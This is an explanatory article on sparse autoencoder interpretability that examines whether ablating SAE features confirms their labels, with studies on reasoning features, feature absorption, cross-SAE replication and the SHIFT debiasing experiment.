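Removing all the supposedly unimportant parts at once would be a much weaker test. If two parts push the output in opposite directions and cancel out, removing both leaves the output unchanged, so the weaker test would classify both as unimportant. The stricter test would keep them because removing only one changes the output.

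The same standard could apply to SAE features. In the overdetermined example, either a or b can count as unimportant if the other stays, but they can't both count as unimportant, because removing both flips the answer. The test therefore prevents a researcher from overlooking the pair, but it doesn't show that both features were contributing.

Bushnaq and colleagues' own results show how hard the standard is to meet. They applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters and found that about 205 of nearly 10,000 active parts mattered at an average token. They then searched for a damaging combination of the other parts. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160, so parts classed as unimportant could still severely disrupt the output in certain combinations.

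They don't think a good decomposition has to withstand every such attack, and hidden pathways are one reason to agree. In the earlier example, where removing *a* activated the silent unit *u*, *a* would count as important under the stricter test, even though deleting *u* would leave every ordinary answer unchanged. Passing a thorough version of this test is strong evidence that a feature plays no part in the answer on that input, but failing it is much weaker evidence that the feature normally plays a part.

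## Does a flip confirm what the feature is said to represent?

If ablating a feature labelled "French" flips an answer, that is evidence that removing the feature causes the answer to change. It does not show that the model used the concept of French to reach the answer, because the label plays no part in the ablation. The same flip would have occurred if the feature had been labelled "cooking".

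The claim about what a feature represents needs its own evidence. A label may misdescribe the inputs that activate the feature, or describe them correctly but be little help in predicting how later layers use it. Most labels are based on inputs that activate the feature strongly, so they may not describe its effects. Hoang and colleagues note that features with clear input-based descriptions may have weak or unexpected effects on the output.

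### "Reasoning" features that respond to a few words

Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer. Several research groups have looked for features behind this reasoning by comparing how strongly features activate on reasoning text and on ordinary text. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such features respond to reasoning or only to the wording that usually comes with it.

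They ranked features by Cohen's d, the difference in a feature's average strength between the two kinds of text, divided by the pooled standard deviation. They kept the top 100 for each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each feature, they found the tokens on which it was strongest and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text, for example by putting three at the start. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features became significantly stronger.

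That range includes weak effects, because an increase of d = 0.2 was enough to count. Ma and colleagues also tried at least six ways of inserting tokens and classified each feature by the one with the strongest effect. Even so, inserted tokens had a large effect (d of at least 0.8) on 23% to 66% of the features in their main results, which is a lot for features that are supposed to represent reasoning.

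They then used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to search for counterexamples to 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted tokens. For each feature, the model generated a hypothesis about what it detects, wrote ordinary text that should activate it, and reworded reasoning text so that it should no longer activate. Ordinary text counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half its maximum strength on the original reasoning samples, and reworded reasoning counted if activation stayed below a tenth of that maximum. The search found both kinds of counterexample for every feature, and none of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks".

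Ma and colleagues think the SAE's preference for sparsity may explain this. In a simplified model, they write the activation on reasoning text as a·v₁ + b·g. Here v₁ is a fixed direction for a cue such as the word "wait", and g is a random vector, with an average squared length of 1, that spreads over k − 1 other directions. It stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another. If all the directions are at right angles and the SAE pays a penalty of λ times the sum of its strengths, each strength shrinks by λ/2, and any strength below λ/2 becomes zero. The cue keeps a strength of a − λ/2. The squared length of what remains of the varied part is, on average, at most

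b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

With a = b = 1, λ = 0.5 and 256 other directions, the reconstruction retains 75% of the cue's strength but less than 0.01% of the varied part's squared length. The rest goes into the reconstruction error. Real SAEs have thousands of features, and some of them could represent particular kinds of reasoning step, so the calculation shows only how the problem could arise.

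Ablating a feature that detects a cue could still flip answers. Suppose a feature labelled "self-correction" makes the model more likely to write "wait", and writing "wait" leads it to recheck its work. Ablating the feature might change the final answer even if the feature plays no part in the checking. Ma and colleagues make a similar point about strengthening such a feature.

They strengthened three of the top candidate features in Gemma-3-12B, one at a time, by adding twice the feature's highest recorded strength, but they did not ablate any features. AIME is a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

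| Feature strengthened | AIME accuracy | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

A fall from 37.9% to 13.6% on GPQA is large, although the paper's later version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (ICML 2026), describes the effect on benchmark scores as small. The lower score is below the 25% expected from guessing among GPQA's four options, so the model may often have failed to give a usable answer. If so, the edit mostly damaged the model, and the result provides little evidence about what the feature represents. Ma and colleagues also warn against judging a feature's label by steering results.

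Their conclusion applies to single features that researchers chose by comparing texts. Reasoning could still involve many features at once, or features that respond to both wording and reasoning.

### A French feature that affects writing but not understanding

A label can describe a feature's inputs correctly and still suggest too broad an effect. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, also from ICML 2026, reports that ablating a single French-specific feature in Gemma 3 suppressed the model's writing in French but did not impair its understanding of French or its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

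A researcher who checked only whether the model still replied in French would have seen a flip and might have concluded that the model could no longer use French. The label "writing in French" describes the feature's effect better than "French" does. The study concludes that such edits change what a model tends to produce but don't change its knowledge.

The model still understands French after the ablation, so ablating this feature does not remove its knowledge of French. The model may still use the feature to understand French normally, since other features that carry the same information could make up for its loss.

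*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) provides better support for language labels. It ablated two features for each language and found that prediction loss rose much more on text in that language than on text in others. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several French features together had an effect beyond their separate effects, but only on French text. The labels therefore matched the languages that ablation affected most. However, prediction loss can't show whether ablation impaired understanding or writing, because predicting the next word of a French text requires both.

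### Labels that anyone can check

Labels such as "reasoning" are hard to test partly because people disagree about what counts as reasoning. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, avoided this problem by studying features that are active on one word and its variants. They covered six language models and three families of SAEs trained in different ways. Even for these simple features, only 64% of the published, automatically generated descriptions for GPT-2 Small contained the word itself.

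Researchers subtracted each feature wherever it was active in a sample of web text and measured the change in the logit of the word named by its label. In 178 of 208 layers, the logit fell significantly more than it did with matched controls. On average, then, a feature's label predicts which word becomes less likely when the feature is ablated.

Most of these effects are too small to flip many answers. The table covers four kinds of word, and the last column counts changes in either direction.

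| Kind of word | Share of features | Mean change in logit | Features that changed it by more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and digits | 0.7% | −0.522 | 58% |
| Function words | 4.6% | −0.220 | 38% |
| Proper nouns | 8.4% | −0.070 | 13% |
| Content nouns | 52.0% | −0.063 | 13% |

A feature's label can be correct even if ablating the feature almost never changes an answer, and ablating a mislabeled feature can change many answers.

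Cho and colleagues' choice of features probably explains part of the effect. For the ablation tests, they selected features whose directions resemble the word's input vector. GPT-2 and Gemma use the same vectors to calculate the output logits, so subtracting such a direction tends to lower the word's logit directly, especially when few layers follow. In Gemma-2-2B with Google's SAEs, the mean change was −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.262 in the last quarter. But the effect remained significant in eight of nine comparisons with other features whose directions were similarly close to a word's vector, so selection doesn't explain all of it.

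Features with the same kind of label can also have different effects in different SAEs for the same model. In Gemma-3-1B, ablation had a significant effect in 18 of 25 layers with one family of SAEs, but in only 9 of 26 with another. Cho and colleagues converted the activation at the ablated layer directly into logits and checked where the feature's word ranked. The word stayed within twice its original rank for 68% of features in the first family and 91% in the second, so the activation more often still encoded the word after ablation in the second family.

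The share was even higher, at 96% to 98%, for a third family, LlamaScope. Cho and colleagues tested LlamaScope on different language models, so the models may account for some of that gap. Either way, they are right to advise repeating the ablations after switching to another SAE, even if the labels look the same.

### Feature absorption

Some features match their labels on most inputs but are inactive on particular inputs that fit the label, as the feature for words beginning with S is on "short". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and attribute it to training SAEs to use few features.

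For example, suppose a model represents "begins with S" as (1, 0) and the word "short" as (0, 1). Both apply to the token "short", so its activation is (1, 1). An SAE can reproduce this activation exactly with two active features, one along each direction, or with only a "short" feature that points along (1, 1) while the S feature stays inactive. Training favours the second solution because it has fewer active features.

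The table shows what remains of (1, 1) after an ablation.

| Feature ablated on "short" | Remainder with separate features | Remainder with absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "Begins with S" | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| "Short" | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

With absorption, a feature's label doesn't match what ablating it removes. Ablating the S feature removes nothing in this case, while ablating the "short" feature removes information about the first letter along with the word.

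Either result could mislead a researcher who asks the model for the word's first letter. If ablating the S feature does not flip the answer, the researcher may conclude that the model does not represent first letters. If ablating the "short" feature does flip it, they may conclude that the model remembers each word's spelling separately.

Chanin and colleagues checked this explanation in Gemma-2-2B with a linear probe for words beginning with S. The "short" feature's cosine similarity with the probe's direction is only 0.12, about a fifth of the S feature's. But on the word "short", the "short" feature activates about five times as strongly as the S feature usually does, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's direction. When they removed the component along that direction from the "short" feature and repeated the ablation, the large effect on the spelling answer disappeared,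 which shows that the effect had come from a part of the feature that its label doesn't mention.

They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. Their measure probably misses many cases, because it counts a case only when one feature has a much larger ablation effect than any other and the general feature is completely inactive.

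A feature that does represent some kind of reasoning could also be inactive on certain rewordings because more specific features have absorbed it. So in Ma and colleagues' search, the features' failure to activate on reworded reasoning is weaker evidence against their labels than their activation on ordinary text.

### Does a second SAE give the same result?

If a label describes something in the model and not just in one SAE, a second SAE trained from a different random starting point should have a feature with the same label and effect. Li tested the effects by ablating paired features in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, so the results may not apply to language models.

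A pair passed the test if the two changes in the model's output differed by no more than half the size of the first change. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions, so chance does not explain the 12% to 70% that passed with an ordinary second SAE. But when Li required a feature to pass with all four of the other SAEs in a setting, the shares fell to 8%, 33% and 58% in the three main settings.

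Features with similar directions did not always have similar effects. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 512 pairs had cosine similarities above 0.7 for both their encoder and decoder directions, and 208 of them failed the test. Replacing the partner with a combination of up to eight features hardly helped. In the setting with the most successes, it raised the number of passing pairs from 1,790 to 1,795 out of 2,560.

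Li also tried to test whether features keep their labels. Li labeled a feature with an object category, such as "dog", if at least half of the feature's total strength across the image fell on objects of that category. More than nine in ten features got no label, and Li drew no conclusion about labels.

When both features in a pair had a name, the names agreed in all 201 pairs that passed the ablation test and in 29 of the 30 that failed it. Two features can therefore have the same name but different effects on the model. These pairs involve at most 64 of the sampled features and only broad object categories, so they can't show how often this happens.

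### Matching directions in a toy model

Another way to label a feature is to compare its direction with the direction that represents a known concept. If the two are close, the feature may seem to represent that concept too. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this on a toy model for which the right answers are known. The model compresses 32 input features into eight numbers and is trained to reconstruct them. It learned to represent only 22 of the 32.

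Bal trained SAEs on the eight-number activations and matched each input feature with the SAE feature whose direction was closest. Bal then ablated the matching SAE feature on inputs where only that input feature was present. In a good SAE, all 22 input features had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, but ablating two of the matches had no effect. In a deliberately poor SAE, 18 input features had such a match, and ablating three of those matches had no effect.

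The abstract gives a much higher figure of up to 77%, which it says is for matches above the 0.90 threshold. The figure comes from an earlier run in which ablation had no effect for 17 of the poor SAE's 22 matches. Most of those matches were below the threshold, so the figure does not support the abstract's claim.

In all five cases from the later run, ablation had no effect because the SAE feature was never active on the relevant inputs. The model had stored two input features in opposite directions along one line. SAE strengths cannot be negative, so an SAE feature on that line was active for one input feature and inactive for the other. Bal ignored the sign of the cosine similarity, so the same SAE feature counted as a match for both.

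Keeping the sign would have ruled out these five matches, so they are weak evidence against labelling features by direction. But they show that ablation can miss a direction that still works for steering. When Bal pushed the activation in the direction opposite to the SAE feature's, the output for the other input feature rose strongly.

Bal also estimated directions for 83 concepts from prompts and compared them with the features of a public SAE for GPT-2 Small. Only seven concepts had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and one of the seven matching features was never active on its concept's prompts. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often this happens. A clearer warning is that one SAE feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so its nearest concept would be a poor label for it.

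### Labels that predicted behaviour on new data

The strongest evidence for labels comes from an experiment in which people used them to choose which features to ablate, a method Marks and colleagues call SHIFT. They trained a classifier on activations from Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting either profession or gender.

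Marks and colleagues used attribution scores to find 67 features that affected the classifier's answers. For each feature, they examined the text that activated it most strongly and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women, and ablated all 55.

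They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They had not used any labelled examples from this balanced set to choose the features. In the table, gender accuracy is the share of answers that match the person's gender, so a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

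| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features ablated by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features ablated for their effect on gender accuracy | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons ablated for their effect on gender accuracy | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
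| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The methods in the fourth and fifth rows had an advantage because Marks and colleagues used gender labels from the balanced set to choose the features and neurons. Choosing features by human judgement, without those labels, gave the same profession accuracy as the fourth row and better results for the worst group. With retraining, the classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data.

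Average accuracy fell from 99.3% to 92.5% for male professors and female nurses, whose gender and profession suggest the same answer. It rose from 24.5% to 84.5% for female professors and male nurses, where the two suggest opposite answers. This is what should happen if the ablated features mostly represent gender.

A flip on the training data can't show whether a feature represents women or nursing if the two occur together in that data. Ablating the feature could flip the answer for a female nurse in either case. But if the classifier calls a male nurse a professor because he is a man, removing information about gender should correct the answer, while removing information about nursing should not. New data is a better test of a feature's label when it separates concepts that occurred together in the data used to find the feature.

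General damage is also an unlikely explanation. It can easily flip answers, but it would rarely raise accuracy by 60 percentage points in the groups where the label predicts an improvement while lowering it by only 7 points in the others.

The experiment supports the judgements about the 55 features as a whole, not each label. The result could hold even if some labels were wrong, and the judges had to decide only whether a feature was relevant to profession, not exactly what it represented. They also saw how ablating each feature changed the model's predictions, so their judgements drew on more evidence than labels based only on activating text. They removed 55 of the 67 features, and a less careful selection might also have removed much of the information about gender. Ablating 55 features picked at random from the same 67 would show how much of the improvement depended on their judgement.
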